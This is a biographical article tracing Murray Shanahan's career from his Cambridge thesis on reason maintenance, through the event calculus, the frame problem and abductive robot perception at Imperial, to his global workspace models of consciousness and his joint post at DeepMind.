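# Murray Shanahan: a professional biography, from logic-based AI to Google DeepMind

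## Education, academic posts and the joint appointment at DeepMind

Murray Patrick Shanahan is a British artificial intelligence researcher. He works at Google DeepMind and spent most of his academic career at Imperial College London, where he became Professor of Cognitive Robotics in 2006. *Biography*, his page at Imperial, lists his fields as artificial intelligence, robotics, logic, dynamical systems, computational neuroscience and philosophy of mind. He was scientific advisor on the film *Ex Machina* and has written books on consciousness and the future of AI.

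Shanahan dates the main break in his work to 2000. Until then he worked in logic-based AI, also called symbolic AI, in which a programmer writes knowledge as explicit sentences and a program uses rules of inference to draw conclusions from them. He then turned to the brain and to embodiment, which means having a body with which to sense and act on a world shared with others. His work on machine learning came later. A neural network is a set of simple, connected numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's output fits the data. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward, such as a higher score in a video game. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chatbots run on LLMs.

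### Imperial and Cambridge

Shanahan graduated from Imperial with a First in computer science in 1984 and then went to King's College, Cambridge, for a doctorate. William Clocksin, who co-wrote a standard textbook on the programming language Prolog, supervised his thesis.

At Cambridge, Shanahan gave a great deal of time to philosophy as well as computer science, according to an author's note at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. This led to at least one paper, "Folk Psychology and Naive Physics", which he wrote in 1987, presented at a conference on Alan Turing in 1990 and published in 1996 in an Oxford University Press volume on Turing's legacy. His interest in the philosophy of mind is therefore as old as his technical work, though most of his philosophical writing came much later.

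The Cambridge library catalogue dates Shanahan's doctoral thesis to 1987, while he gives 1988 for the degree. The profiles at Edge, a website of essays and conversations on science, and at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP's *Professor Murray Shanahan*) also give 1988, but they follow his wording so closely that they hardly count as separate evidence. Both years are probably right. Shanahan started a research job at Imperial in 1987, which fits with his finishing the thesis that year and receiving the degree the next.

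### The thesis: reasoning without starting again

The thesis has the title *Exploiting dependencies in search and inference mechanisms*, and its subject is a kind of wasted effort. A program that reasons from assumptions often has to change one of them, because a measurement turns out to be wrong or because somebody wants to know what would follow if things were otherwise. The crude remedy is to throw away all the conclusions and derive them again. A reason maintenance system avoids this by keeping a record of which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Here is a small case:

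1. The battery has charge. (assumption)
2. The bulb works. (assumption)
3. The lamp will light. (from 1 and 2)

The system records that line 3 depends on lines 1 and 2. If somebody tests the battery and finds it flat, the system withdraws line 1 and every conclusion that depends on it, including line 3. Line 2 stays because the test had no bearing on the bulb. When a fresh battery goes in, the system restores line 1, and line 3 with it, without repeating the inference, because it kept a record of it.

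A conclusion can also have more than one support. If the lamp runs off the mains too, the system stores a second, independent reason for line 3, so the conclusion still holds when the battery is flat. Storing reasons saves little work when there are only three lines, but it saves nearly all of the work in a program with many thousands of conclusions when a given change affects only a dozen.

Shanahan's contribution was to apply these ideas to logic programming, as he explains in *Murray Shanahan's Publications*, a list at Linköping University. A logic program consists of facts and rules, and running it means searching for a proof. Prolog is the best-known logic programming language. In Prolog, the lamp example becomes one rule (the lamp lights if the battery has charge and the bulb works) and two facts. When a user asks whether the lamp lights, the Prolog interpreter works backwards, finding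 a rule whose conclusion matches the question and then looking for facts or further rules that establish its conditions. If several rules match, it tries one, and if that fails, it goes back and tries the next. These choices form a branching space of possible proofs, which can be enormous in a large program.

The Prolog interpreters of the time kept no record of the search space. Shanahan (1987), in *An Incremental Theorem Prover*, a three-page conference paper, pointed out that they therefore had to explore the whole space again after any change to the axioms (the facts and rules), even if the change affected little of it. The paper describes a prover that works much like Prolog but records the structure of the space while exploring it. When the user alters the axioms slightly and asks for proofs of the same formulae, the prover uses the record to search efficiently.

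In the lamp example, if the fact that the bulb works is left out, the search establishes that the battery has charge, then fails at the bulb and returns no. When the missing fact is added, an ordinary interpreter starts again from the lamp and proves the point about the battery a second time. A prover that has kept the structure of the failed search can resume at the bulb, the only place where anything has changed. To do this, it must record dead ends as well as successful proofs, because a new axiom can open a branch that had been closed. This record contains more than the note beside line 3 did, and it takes up memory.

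Shanahan wanted such a prover not only for efficiency but also because, he argued, reasoning about a state of affairs described by axioms often means making a small change to the axioms and working out which theorems change as a result. His doctoral work was already about how to reason when something in the world changes. In the following decade he returned to this subject through the frame problem, which is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged.

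Shanahan's thesis work led to two further publications. "Incrementality and Logic Programming" appeared in 1988 as a chapter in a collection on reason maintenance. A year later, he and Richard Southwick published a 140-page book, *Search, inference and dependencies in artificial intelligence* (Shanahan and Southwick, 1989). His publication list, which runs to 1997, has nothing on reason maintenance after the book, so he seems to have dropped the subject quite soon after his doctorate.

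### From research posts to a chair

The table gives the posts in order.

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | Postdoctoral researcher | Department of Computing, Imperial |
| 1991–1995 | Advanced research fellow | Department of Computing, Imperial |
| 1995–1998 | Senior research fellow | Computer Science, Queen Mary and Westfield College, London |
| 1998–2005 | Lecturer, then Senior Lecturer, then Reader | Electrical Engineering, Imperial |
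| 2005–2006 | Reader | Department of Computing, Imperial |
| From 2006 | Professor of Cognitive Robotics (part-time from 2017) | Department of Computing, Imperial |
| From 2017 | Senior, later principal, research scientist | DeepMind |

Shanahan held only research posts for the first eleven years of his career. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funding body, funded his fellowship from 1991 to 1995. He took his first lectureship in 1998, when he returned to Imperial, and rose through most of the British academic ranks in an engineering department before moving back to Computing. A Reader ranks one step below a full professor. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, explains the rank to Americans as similar to a tenured associate professorship, except that research is the main duty.

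Kowalski also links Shanahan to Imperial's logic programming group. As Kowalski (2002) recalls in *A Short Story of My Life and Work*, the group grew to about 50 people by around 1985, two years before Shanahan returned to the department as a postdoctoral researcher. Kowalski and his colleague Marek Sergot had developed the event calculus, a logical formalism for inferring what is true at a given time from which events have happened and what their effects are. Kowalski credits Shanahan with developing it further and featuring it in a book on the frame problem. Shanahan began publishing on the calculus at Imperial and continued through his fellowship at Queen Mary and Westfield. In the 1990s he also worked briefly on artificial life, the study of lifelike processes such as evolution in computer simulations.

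### The joint post of 2017

In 2017 Shanahan joined DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, and kept his chair at Imperial part-time. DeepMind became Google DeepMind in 2023.

Shanahan negotiated the joint position himself instead of leaving academia outright, because he worried about a brain drain and the damage that the technology industry's hiring frenzy might do to universities. Companies were then recruiting AI academics on terms that universities could not match. Ian Sample reported on the losses in *The Guardian* in November 2017, in an article that included Shanahan and carried a headline quoting the complaint "We can't compete".

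The joint appointment has clear attractions for both sides. When a professor leaves altogether, the university loses a teacher and a supervisor of the doctoral students who would have become the next generation of academics. A part-time chair preserves some of that teaching and supervision, but the department gets only part of the professor's time, and the arrangement depends on a company that is willing to share a senior employee.

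### Advisory roles

Around the time of the move, Shanahan also had ties to two research centres at Cambridge. By November 2017 he was on the external advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which investigates dangers that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and he was still on it in 2020. *Wired UK* reported in October 2016 that he was leading one of the first nine projects at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the opportunities and risks of AI. Nick Bostrom of Oxford and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, both prominent writers on the risks of AI, were leading others.

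Shanahan came to these roles with a moderate view of the danger from AI. In December 2014 he told BBC News that AI researchers were not substantially worried, although the public was, and that the right position was probably somewhere in between. He thought researchers would do well to start thinking about the risk to humanity already, well before any system that could pose it existed. He was by then a fairly regular guest on British radio and television, and he has spoken at the Cheltenham Science Festival and the World Science Festival in New York.

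### Present positions

Shanahan's title at DeepMind has changed since 2017. He is a "senior research scientist" in his Edge biography, which dates from after the move, and in the notes to a July 2024 podcast, Metacast's *Machines Don't Think Like Us* (2024). By April 2025 he was a "Principal Scientist" in the notes to Google DeepMind's own podcast, *Consciousness, Reasoning and the Philosophy of AI with Murray Shanahan* (2025). He now uses "principal research scientist" in both his full biography and a shorter *Biography*. He was therefore promoted by April 2025. The promotion may well have come before July 2024, because podcast hosts tend to copy whatever biography they find, even if it is out of date.

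His position at Imperial is less clear. As of March 2026, the shorter biography still gave his title as Professor of Cognitive Robotics. However, the *Emeritus and honorary staff* page of Imperial's Department of Computing lists him as "Emeritus Professor in Artificial Intelligence", and the department's list of serving academics, *Academic staff*, does not include him. The department's *Artificial Intelligence* page still gives his old title, but it looks out of date because it also lists Stephen Muggleton as a serving professor of machine learning, and Muggleton is now emeritus too.

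The department's two current lists are better evidence of who holds a post at Imperial than Shanahan's personal page, which he may not have updated. He is therefore best described as an emeritus professor at Imperial and a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind. Professors use the emeritus title after giving up their post, so the part-time chair he negotiated in 2017 has probably ended, though the year is uncertain.

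## The frame problem and reasoning robots, 1989 to 2005

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, encountered the frame problem while working out how to describe actions in formal logic. In a 2017 Y Combinator interview, *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor*, Shanahan gave the example of moving a microphone, which doesn't change the colour of the walls. People know this without being told, but a program that reasons in logic can't conclude it unless one of its sentences covers the walls.

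One remedy is to write frame axioms, each stating that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged. A description with 100 actions and 100 changeable properties has 10,000 such pairs. Since most actions affect very little, nearly every pair needs its own axiom, and each new action adds about 100 more. A solution to the frame problem has to support the same conclusions without anyone writing all these axioms.

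Shanahan had given the frame problem a chapter in his doctoral thesis, and it remained his main subject through the 1990s. Philosophers use the name for a wider puzzle about relevance, which he later took up with the psychologist Bernard Baars. Shanahan met McCarthy in about 1988 at one of the small workshops for researchers on logic and common sense, and later stayed at Stanford as his guest at least twice, for a few weeks each time. Shanahan (2018) recalls in *The Space of Possible Minds* that McCarthy could always produce some crazy example of human behaviour that refuted a whole theory. Much of the field worked this way, testing its formalisms on simple stories that any child could follow.

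### The event calculus

Kowalski and Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986 to represent events in logic programs, especially for databases. Shanahan kept the basic design of inferring what is true from events and their effects, but restated it in first-order predicate calculus, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". He added circumscription, a rule of default reasoning that McCarthy had published in 1980, by which a predicate is taken to be true only of the things it has to be true of. In 1990, Shanahan also extended the calculus to continuous change, such as the rising water level in a vessel.

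The clearest account of the result is a tutorial from 1999 by Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*. Its basic notion is the fluent, meaning anything that can change over time, such as whether a gun has a bullet in it. The simple version of the calculus uses these formulae:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| InitiallyP(f) | Fluent f holds from time 0 |
| Happens(a, t) | Action a occurs at time t |
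| Initiates(a, f, t) | Fluent f starts to hold after action a at time t |
| Terminates(a, f, t) | Fluent f ceases to hold after action a at time t |
| HoldsAt(f, t) | Fluent f holds at time t |
| Clipped(t1, f, t2) | Some event terminates f between t1 and t2 |

Three axioms connect them. The arrow ← means "if", ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ∃ means "there exists".

**SC1.** HoldsAt(f, t) ← InitiallyP(f) ∧ ¬Clipped(0, f, t)

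In words, a fluent holds now if it held at the start and nothing has terminated it since.

**SC2.** HoldsAt(f, t2) ← t1 < t2 ∧ Initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ Happens(a, t1) ∧ ¬Clipped(t1, f, t2)

A fluent also holds now if some earlier event initiated it and nothing has terminated it since that event.

**SC3.** Clipped(t1, f, t2) ↔ ∃a, t [Happens(a, t) ∧ t1 < t < t2 ∧ Terminates(a, f, t)]

This defines "clipped": an event that terminates the fluent occurs between the two times.

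These axioms look sufficient, since they seem to make every fluent persist until something ends it. The Yale shooting scenario shows what is missing. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published it in 1987, and in Shanahan's version somebody loads a gun, sneezes and then shoots. Three rules describe the effects:

- Initiates(Load, Loaded, t)
- Initiates(Shoot, Dead, t) ← HoldsAt(Loaded, t)
- Terminates(Shoot, Alive, t) ← HoldsAt(Loaded, t)

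In the story, the victim is alive at the start, Load happens at T1, Sneeze at T2 and Shoot at T3. The victim should be dead at T4, a little later.

That conclusion does not follow. Deriving Dead at T4 from SC2 requires showing that the shot initiates Dead, which requires the gun to be loaded at T3. SC2 also gives Loaded at T3, but only if nothing has clipped it since T1. A sneeze occurred in the meantime, and no sentence in the theory rules out Terminates(Sneeze, Loaded, T2). The theory is therefore consistent with the sneeze having unloaded the gun and the victim having survived. It is also consistent with some unmentioned event having unloaded the gun, or even with "Sneeze" and "Shoot" being two names for one action.

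### Circumscribing in two parts

The confusion of names is easy to fix, with axioms stating that differently named actions and fluents are different. For the rest Shanahan uses circumscription, and he applies it to the effects of actions and the occurrence of events separately. With Σ for the effect rules, Δ for the story, SC for the three axioms and Ω for the axioms about names, the full theory is:

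CIRC[Σ ; Initiates, Terminates] ∧ CIRC[Δ ; Happens] ∧ SC ∧ Ω

Circumscribing Σ makes the listed effects the only effects. The rule for termination, for example, becomes an equivalence:

Terminates(a, f, t) ↔ a = Shoot ∧ f = Alive ∧ HoldsAt(Loaded, t)

(The tutorial prints Dead for Alive in this formula, evidently a slip.) Circumscribing Δ likewise makes the load, the sneeze and the shot the only events. The death now follows:

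1. Load happens at T1 and initiates Loaded.
2. The only event between T1 and T3 is the sneeze. Only shooting terminates anything, and sneezing is not shooting, so nothing clips Loaded.
3. By SC2 the gun is loaded at T3, so the shot initiates Dead.
4. Nothing happens between T3 and T4, so by SC2 the victim is dead at T4.

Nobody had to write a rule that sneezing leaves a gun loaded, and adding a cough or a telephone call to the story does not require changing the existing rules.

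The separation avoids a problem that Hanks and McDermott had found with an obvious approach, which is to minimise change across the whole theory at once. That approach allows two stories. In the expected one, the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. In the other, the gun mysteriously unloads itself before the shot and the victim lives. Each contains a change that the other avoids, so preferring less change does not rule out either. In Shanahan's scheme, the effects of a sneeze depend on the effect rules alone. The story plays no part in that circumscription, so the sneeze can no longer be given the extra effect of unloading the gun just because this would avoid the victim's death.

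Shanahan lists four other papers from 1992 to 1995 that use the same technique, and he compares it to a method of the Swedish researcher Erik Sandewall. The technique is also practical because, for most of the theories Shanahan cared about, a theorem of Vladimir Lifschitz reduces the circumscriptions to ordinary equivalences like the one above, which are far easier to compute with.

### How far he thought the problem solved

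Shanahan gives the full treatment in his 1997 book, *Solving the Frame Problem*. Its table of contents lists the rival approaches, including several other ways of minimising change, before the event calculus. The version in the tutorial comes from chapter 16, "Forced Separation". The epilogue's title, "Is the Frame Problem Solved?", is less definite than the book's.

His other writing from the period suggests that he thought the logical problem was solved for a wide range of cases. In the tutorial he calls his solution straightforward and robust, and he supports this with harder benchmarks. Ray Reiter of the University of Toronto had proposed one in which somebody throws a coin onto a chessboard. The coin may land on a white square, on a black one or across both, but a formalism that simply minimises change tends to exclude "both" because it involves more change than necessary. Shanahan's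 solution allows that outcome. In another benchmark, lifting one side of a full soup bowl spills the soup, while lifting both sides together raises the bowl without spilling it.

Indirect effects needed more care. Shooting a walking turkey should stop it walking as well as kill it. The natural way to express this is a permanent constraint that whatever is walking is alive, but in the event calculus this produces a contradiction, because no event has directly terminated the walking. Shanahan replaced the constraint with a rule that any action which terminates Alive also terminates Walking. He noted that his rule, unlike the constraint, did not allow a dead turkey to be brought back to life by making it walk. Such repairs work, but someone has to notice that they are needed. Shanahan described his calculus as one point in a space of possible formalisms that researchers did not yet fully understand.

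Rob Miller was Shanahan's main collaborator on this side of the work. McCarthy and Hayes's formalism, the situation calculus, is best suited to reasoning about the results of hypothetical sequences of actions. In 1994 Miller and Shanahan published a way to add narratives, meaning events that actually occur at particular times. They followed it in 1996 with a paper on discontinuities in the event calculus. According to Philosophie.ch's bibliography *Murray Shanahan*, they also wrote about alternative formulations of the event calculus for a 2002 volume in Kowalski's honour.

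### A robot that explains its bumps

By the mid-1990s Shanahan wanted to use these formalisms in a robot. Reiter and his colleagues at Toronto had started a field they named cognitive robotics. They wanted to revive the ideals of Shakey, a mobile robot built by the Stanford Research Institute around 1970 that reasoned about its surroundings in logical sentences. Shanahan's contribution concerned perception and was based on the idea in the title of his 1989 paper, "Prediction Is Deduction but Explanation Is Abduction". Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it.

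The basic paper appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 1996. Shanahan, in *Robotics and the Common Sense Informatic Situation*, treats a robot's sensor readings as observations in need of explanation. The task is to find a map M such that:

B ∧ E ∧ N ∧ M ⊨ Ψ

Here B is general knowledge about action, change, space and shape, E relates objects to the robot's sensors, N records the robot's movements, and Ψ is the set of sensor readings. The symbol ⊨ means the readings follow logically from everything to its left.

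His example is the Rug Warrior, a cheap wheeled robot with 32K of memory and three bump switches around its edge. In the worked case, he models the robot as a disc of radius 0.5 that moves one unit of distance per unit of time. It sets off almost due east at time 0 and stops at 2.8. At 3.3 it turns 90 degrees to the left, and at 3.8 it moves off again, heading slightly west of north. Both forward switches close at about 5.5.

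Shanahan first puts a rectangular obstacle, A, on the map and deduces that the switches will close at about 5.5 and at no other time. Abduction reverses this reasoning. The switch events and the movements become the data, and a map containing A is a hypothesis that explains them.

The hypothesis must also account for the absence of bumps. Otherwise an explanation could include a phantom obstacle that stops the robot early, with the other obstacles shifted to compensate. For the same reason, the theory treats space as empty unless something on the map fills it. Even so, infinitely many maps fit a single collision. In a longer version with the same title, published by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Shanahan gives a bizarre example in which a solid object fills all of space except for a tunnel that exactly matches the robot's path. A usable system therefore has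 to restrict which shapes a hypothesis can include.

The theory also treats the collision and the closing of the switch as separate events, although a single event would have been simpler. A broken switch can miss a collision, and a raindrop can short the contacts without one. Shanahan wanted to build into the robot the assumption that an external world causes its sensor readings.

### Noise, and what was built

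The ECAI paper assumes perfect motors and sensors and leaves noise to a companion paper, *Noise and the Common Sense Informatic Situation for a Mobile Robot*. The longer AAAI version explains how motor noise is treated. Real wheels slip or turn at slightly different speeds, so after travelling for a time d the robot may be anywhere in a circle of radius d × ε around its expected position. If ε is 0.1, the robot will be within 0.2 of that position after two units of time.

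Each new movement starts from the robot's actual position, so the uncertainty is about where places are relative to each other. A robot can map one corner of a room accurately, then cross to another and map that accurately too, but it won't know exactly how far apart the two corners are.

Noise also changes what counts as an explanation. If the robot's position is uncertain, no map entails that a switch closes at exactly 5.5, so Shanahan no longer requires the map to entail the readings, only to be consistent with them. He proves that this weaker definition agrees with the original one when ε is zero and the initial description is complete.

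Shanahan designed an algorithm for building maps, proved it correct against the logical specification and wrote it in C. In preliminary experiments, the Rug Warrior explored an enclosure and recorded its movements and bumps, and the C program processed the record afterwards. The logic served as a standard for judging the program, and no theorem prover ran on the robot. The work did not yet cover moving obstacles, richer sensors or steering the robot by its own map.

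### Objections from roboticists and logicians

Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the best-known critic of logic-based AI. He built robots from simple loops between sensing and acting, and in 1991 he complained that research on knowledge representation focused on anomalies in formal systems that nobody used for any practical task. The Yale shooting literature was an easy target for this criticism. Shanahan cited the remark and offered his robot paper as an answer, since in it the same formalism specified a program that processed real data. The reply was fair but limited, because during the experiments the robot itself ran on a control architecture of the type Brooks had invented.

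Logicians also had objections. From 1997 to 1998 an electronic journal held an open review of the long version of the work, Shanahan's *A Logical Account of the Common Sense Informatic Situation for a Mobile Robot*. Paulo Santos pointed out that logical abduction is NP-hard in general, so the worst cases are thought to need impossibly long computations. He also asked what the logic was for if no theorem prover used it. Chitta Baral said that one could start from the simpler mathematical description late in the paper, prove the algorithm correct against that, and leave out most of the logic. An anonymous referee asked whether there had been any systematic experiments and judged Shanahan's treatment of complexity superficial.

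Shanahan answered that such results describe worst cases, and that practical problems often fall into an easier class. For example, his own circumscriptions always reduced to a form that Prolog could handle efficiently. He added that no robot should have unlimited time to think, because the world changes and makes unfinished reasoning irrelevant. This is sensible engineering, but it does not show that abduction is fast enough for a robot with more than bump switches. He largely agreed with Santos on the role of logic. He preferred to use a theorem prover, and said that a simpler description of the robot's surroundings was making this more feasible.

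### From Shakey to vision

Shanahan had such a system running by 2000. *Reinventing Shakey* describes a theorem prover that controls a real robot at a high level, interleaving sensing, planning and acting. The event calculus suits this because perception and planning are both forms of abduction. In perception the program searches for objects that would explain a sensor reading, and in planning it searches for actions that would achieve a goal.

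Mark Witkowski worked with him on this control system. Their paper of the same year, *High-Level Robot Control Through Logic*, presents two programs for a mobile robot, one for navigation and one for building maps. Each program is a collection of logical formulae about the robot and its environment, and the two share much of their code. The map-building program also includes a rudimentary way to set knowledge as a goal, so that the robot can act to find something out. In 2004 Witkowski and Shanahan published a method of event calculus planning that uses satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true.

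Vision was much harder to interpret than touch. A bump switch gives few readings, all worth explaining, whereas a camera image is full of edges, most of which are shadows or the grain of the table. In his 2002 paper *A Logical Account of Perception Incorporating Feedback and Expectation*, Shanahan admits that his 1996 account breaks down for vision because it tries to explain all the data and because information flows only upwards, from the sensors to the reasoning.

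The example in that paper is a humanoid robot's camera image of a block with two differently coloured halves, one of them almost lost in shadow. The edges the software first detects fit the wrong outline slightly better than the right one. Making the edge detector more sensitive everywhere would produce too many false lines to interpret. Shanahan instead works out what else each hypothesis predicts in the image and increases the sensitivity only in those places.

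A small numerical case shows the method at work. Each feature in the image has a strength between 0 and 1, and only features above 0.4 count at first. If a hypothesis H explains n such features, its initial score is:

V₀(H) = (1 − 1/(n + 1)) × (the average strength of those features)

Hypothesis H1 explains features of strength 0.63, 0.81 and 0.72 and scores 0.54. Hypothesis H2 explains features of strength 0.81, 0.72 and 0.81 and scores 0.58, so H2 leads at first. Each hypothesis also predicts a feature that was too faint to be counted initially. The feature H1 predicts has a strength of 0.36, which is enough to confirm it, while the feature H2 predicts has a strength of only 0.20 and counts as absent. After one round of feedback, H1 leads by 0.58 to 0.56, and the scores eventually settle at 0.80 for H1 and 0.00 for H2.

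A final score of zero is too harsh for a hypothesis that explains three strong features. Shanahan calls the score an artefact of the thresholds and offers a probabilistic measure as a less extreme alternative. He also says that the behaviour is sensitive to the chosen constants and that his experiments were limited.

David Randell was the other main partner in the vision work. With Witkowski and Shanahan, he wrote a 2001 paper on what a moving robot can learn about objects from how they hide one another and shift in the image. In 2004 Randell and Shanahan gave a logical formulation of active vision, in which the system acts to see better. Santos, who had closely questioned the earlier paper, joined Shanahan for a 2002 paper on inferring relations between objects from changes in images.

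In 2005, Shanahan drew this line of research together in *Perception as Abduction*. The theory covers incomplete information, expectation, attention, active perception and the combination of several senses. He also connects the engineer's question of how sensor data becomes a symbol with the philosopher's question of how a mental state can be about something.

### Leaving classical AI

By the time that article appeared, he had turned away from the approach behind it. He has explained the change several times, with different emphases. In the 2017 interview he says that by about 2000 he had more or less abandoned classical AI because he did not think it was moving towards human-level intelligence. He decided to study the brain instead, because it was the only known example of something that could think.

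In his 2018 account, Shanahan gives more weight to Brooks. Critics of symbolic AI held that engineers devised its representations, which should have come from an agent's own interaction with the world. Shanahan says he felt as early as the 1990s that Brooks had a point. He did not accept the more radical claim that intelligence needs no representations at all, and he observes that neural network researchers now talk about representations without embarrassment. More recently, in *Deep Learning*, he has made a similar criticism of his own early work, saying that formal logic is far removed from the bodily experience in which common sense is rooted.

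These accounts are consistent if the change was gradual. In 1996 Shanahan was still defending logic against Brooks, and he says in *Research* that he had moved into robotics while keeping some commitment to classical AI. He published papers on logic until 2005, well after the break he dates to 2000, though journal articles often appear some time after the work. The robots probably helped change his mind. Bump switches had suited the logic well, but by 2002 the vision system needed numerical scores, thresholds and feedback, and he was comparing its behaviour to a neural network's.

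Shanahan says that by leaving symbolic AI he threw away the reputation he had built there, and that with any sense he would have stayed for the rest of his career. McCarthy's own ideas had seemed crazy at first, and Shanahan felt that he was being truer to McCarthy by leaving his kind of AI than the people who kept to it were. He was then in Imperial's Department of Electrical Engineering, where Igor Aleksander, a senior researcher on neural networks, had begun to work openly on consciousness. Shanahan spent a lot of time talking with him about neural networks and the brain, and then started building his own neural models.

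## Consciousness, brain networks and two books, 2005 to 2015

Shanahan's work on consciousness started from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in a 1988 book. Baars proposed that the brain runs many specialist processes in parallel, for jobs such as recognising faces or planning movements. These processes compete and cooperate for access to a shared channel, the global workspace, which broadcasts the winning information to all of them. In this theory, only the broadcast information is conscious.

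The theory attracted Shanahan partly because it had roots in AI, as he recalls in *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*. One of its sources was the blackboard architecture, in which separate programs post partial results where all the others can read them. The theory also had experimental support. In a 2001 brain-imaging study, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed words at people and used a second image to stop them noticing some of them. The unnoticed words activated only the visual areas that handle words, while the noticed words also activated regions towards the top and front of the brain.

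### The philosophers' frame problem

Philosophers, above all Jerry Fodor, had asked how a mind finds the few relevant things among all it knows. In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) used the theory to answer this philosophical version of the frame problem.

Daniel Dennett had illustrated the difficulty with a story about a robot that has to fetch an object from a room before a bomb goes off. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls out the wagon without noticing that the bomb comes too. A second robot tries to work out every consequence of moving the wagon, and the bomb explodes before it finishes. A third is meant to consider only relevant consequences, but the bomb explodes while it is listing the irrelevant ones. Fodor thought the problem was fundamental because, in reasoning by analogy, anything a person knows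 might be relevant, and searching all of it would take too long.

Shanahan and Baars first reply that a large store of knowledge is not in itself an obstacle. Searching a balanced, ordered tree of n items takes about log₂ n steps, so a billion items need only about 30. They then question the assumption that one central process does the searching. Suppose somebody sees an elephant in an inkblot. Fodor's account suggests a process that tries a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reaches the elephant. In a global workspace, a specialist process for elephant shapes is always running, and a blot of the right shape activates it strongly. Each specialist can compute its own relevance score, and the one with the highest score gets access to the workspace. With enough parallel hardware, adding specialists does not slow the search.

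Shanahan and Baars also compare the theory with existing computer models of analogy. The closest match is LISA, by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak. In LISA, long-term memories respond in parallel, while the detailed comparison proceeds one step at a time. Hummel and Holyoak had designed LISA to reproduce human performance, including the trouble people have with unnatural analogies, so the match gives the theory some independent support.

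The argument is weakest on how a specialist process determines whether it is relevant. An elephant detector can easily respond to an inkblot that looks like an elephant, but it is much less clear how knowledge of tides would register as useful for a problem about bank lending. Shanahan and Baars admit that the inkblot is a case of literal similarity, not true analogy. They make a good case that ordinary science can address the problem, but go too far in claiming that the architecture dissolves it.

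### Block's challenge and the 2007 reply

In 2007, the philosopher Ned Block challenged global workspace theory in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. The theory ties phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, to cognitive access, which makes information available for reasoning and report. Block distinguished the two and argued that people experience more than they can access.

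Block's main evidence includes an experiment by Rogier Landman and colleagues. People saw eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again with a line pointing to one of them. They had to say whether that rectangle had turned. Judging by their scores, they could keep track of about four. When the line appeared during the blank screen instead, up to 1.5 seconds after the first rectangles had gone, the figure rose to between six and seven. People also reported having seen all or nearly all of the rectangles. Block concluded that experience had held almost the whole display, while working memory, which he equated with the workspace, could hold only about four items.

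Shanahan and Baars replied to Block in the same issue of the journal, under the title "Global workspace theory emerges unscathed". They said he had confused the workspace with working memory, which can hold items unconsciously. On their account, the brain broadcasts information about the whole display while the display is visible, in episodes of around a tenth of a second, and this leaves a fragile trace in short-term memory. The pointer prompts the brain to retrieve one part of the trace and broadcast it again. Retrieval, or just the passage of time, degrades the rest.

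This shows that the experiment is compatible with the theory, which was enough to answer Block's argument as he had put it. It does not show that the whole display was broadcast, and Shanahan and Baars conceded that broadcast needed more empirical support. Claire Sergent and Geraint Rees also rejected Block's conclusion in the same issue, but they explained the result differently. They suggested that people may consciously access only the rough character of the uncued items and mistake this for seeing everything. Both accounts fit the scores, so the scores are not evidence for one over the other.

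### A robot that rehearses its actions

Meanwhile, Shanahan had built a small working system, described in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006). It combines Baars's theory with the hypothesis that thinking is simulated interaction with the world. It has two loops. The outer loop runs from the robot's camera to its motors and produces an immediate response. The inner loop predicts what the robot would see after an action, then feeds the prediction back as if it were a new sight, which lets it predict the results of several actions in sequence. A veto holds back each action until its salience, a measure of its priority, is high enough.

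The network had almost 40,000 artificial neurons and more than 3 million connections. Shanahan used a type of neuron devised by Igor Aleksander, his colleague at Imperial. It stores input patterns and their outputs in a lookup table, and responds to a new input with the output of the closest stored pattern. For example, if 1011 is stored with the output 6, 1010 also gives 6 because only one digit differs.

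For the test, a simulated two-wheeled robot stood among a green, a red and a blue cylinder and could see only the one in front of it. Shanahan had trained the system to treat red as bad and blue as good, and to prefer turning right when it saw green. Turning right would bring the red cylinder into view. A typical run went as follows:

| Cycle | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The green cylinder comes into view |
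| 4 | Turning right has the highest salience, but the veto holds it back |
| 8 | The predicted view after a right turn, the red cylinder, is in the workspace |
| 11–13 | "Punish" neurons lower the salience of turning right, and turning left takes the lead |
| 20 | The predicted view after a left turn, the blue cylinder, is in the workspace and activates "reward" neurons |
| 22–23 | The veto lifts and the robot turns left |

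The run took about 17 seconds on a desktop computer. Shanahan modelled the situation on a 1949 experiment by Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman, in which rats learned to find food at both ends of a T-shaped maze and then received a shock in one of the end boxes. Afterwards they tended to avoid the turn that led to that box. Shanahan has since described his test as emulating the T-maze, though the simulation used cylinders instead of a maze.

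In the test, rehearsal overruled a reflex, as intended. However, the robot had not learned the predictions or the values of the colours, which a script had supplied beforehand. Shanahan also acknowledged that the system ignored large parts of the space of possible plans. He used the word "conscious" for the system's broadcast states only in quotation marks, because the robot's world and behaviour were so limited.

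### Oscillators between order and disorder

The 2006 network's activity settled into stable patterns separated by short bursts of change. Shanahan suspected that rhythm produced something similar in the brain. The neuroscientist Pascal Fries hypothesised that brain regions exchange information when their electrical rhythms are synchronised and exclude regions that are out of sync. If so, synchrony could account for both broadcast and competition, as Shanahan explains in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*. In a 2012 simulation of spiking neurons, he and his doctoral student Mark Wildie showed that this kind of communication could arise between groups of neurons.

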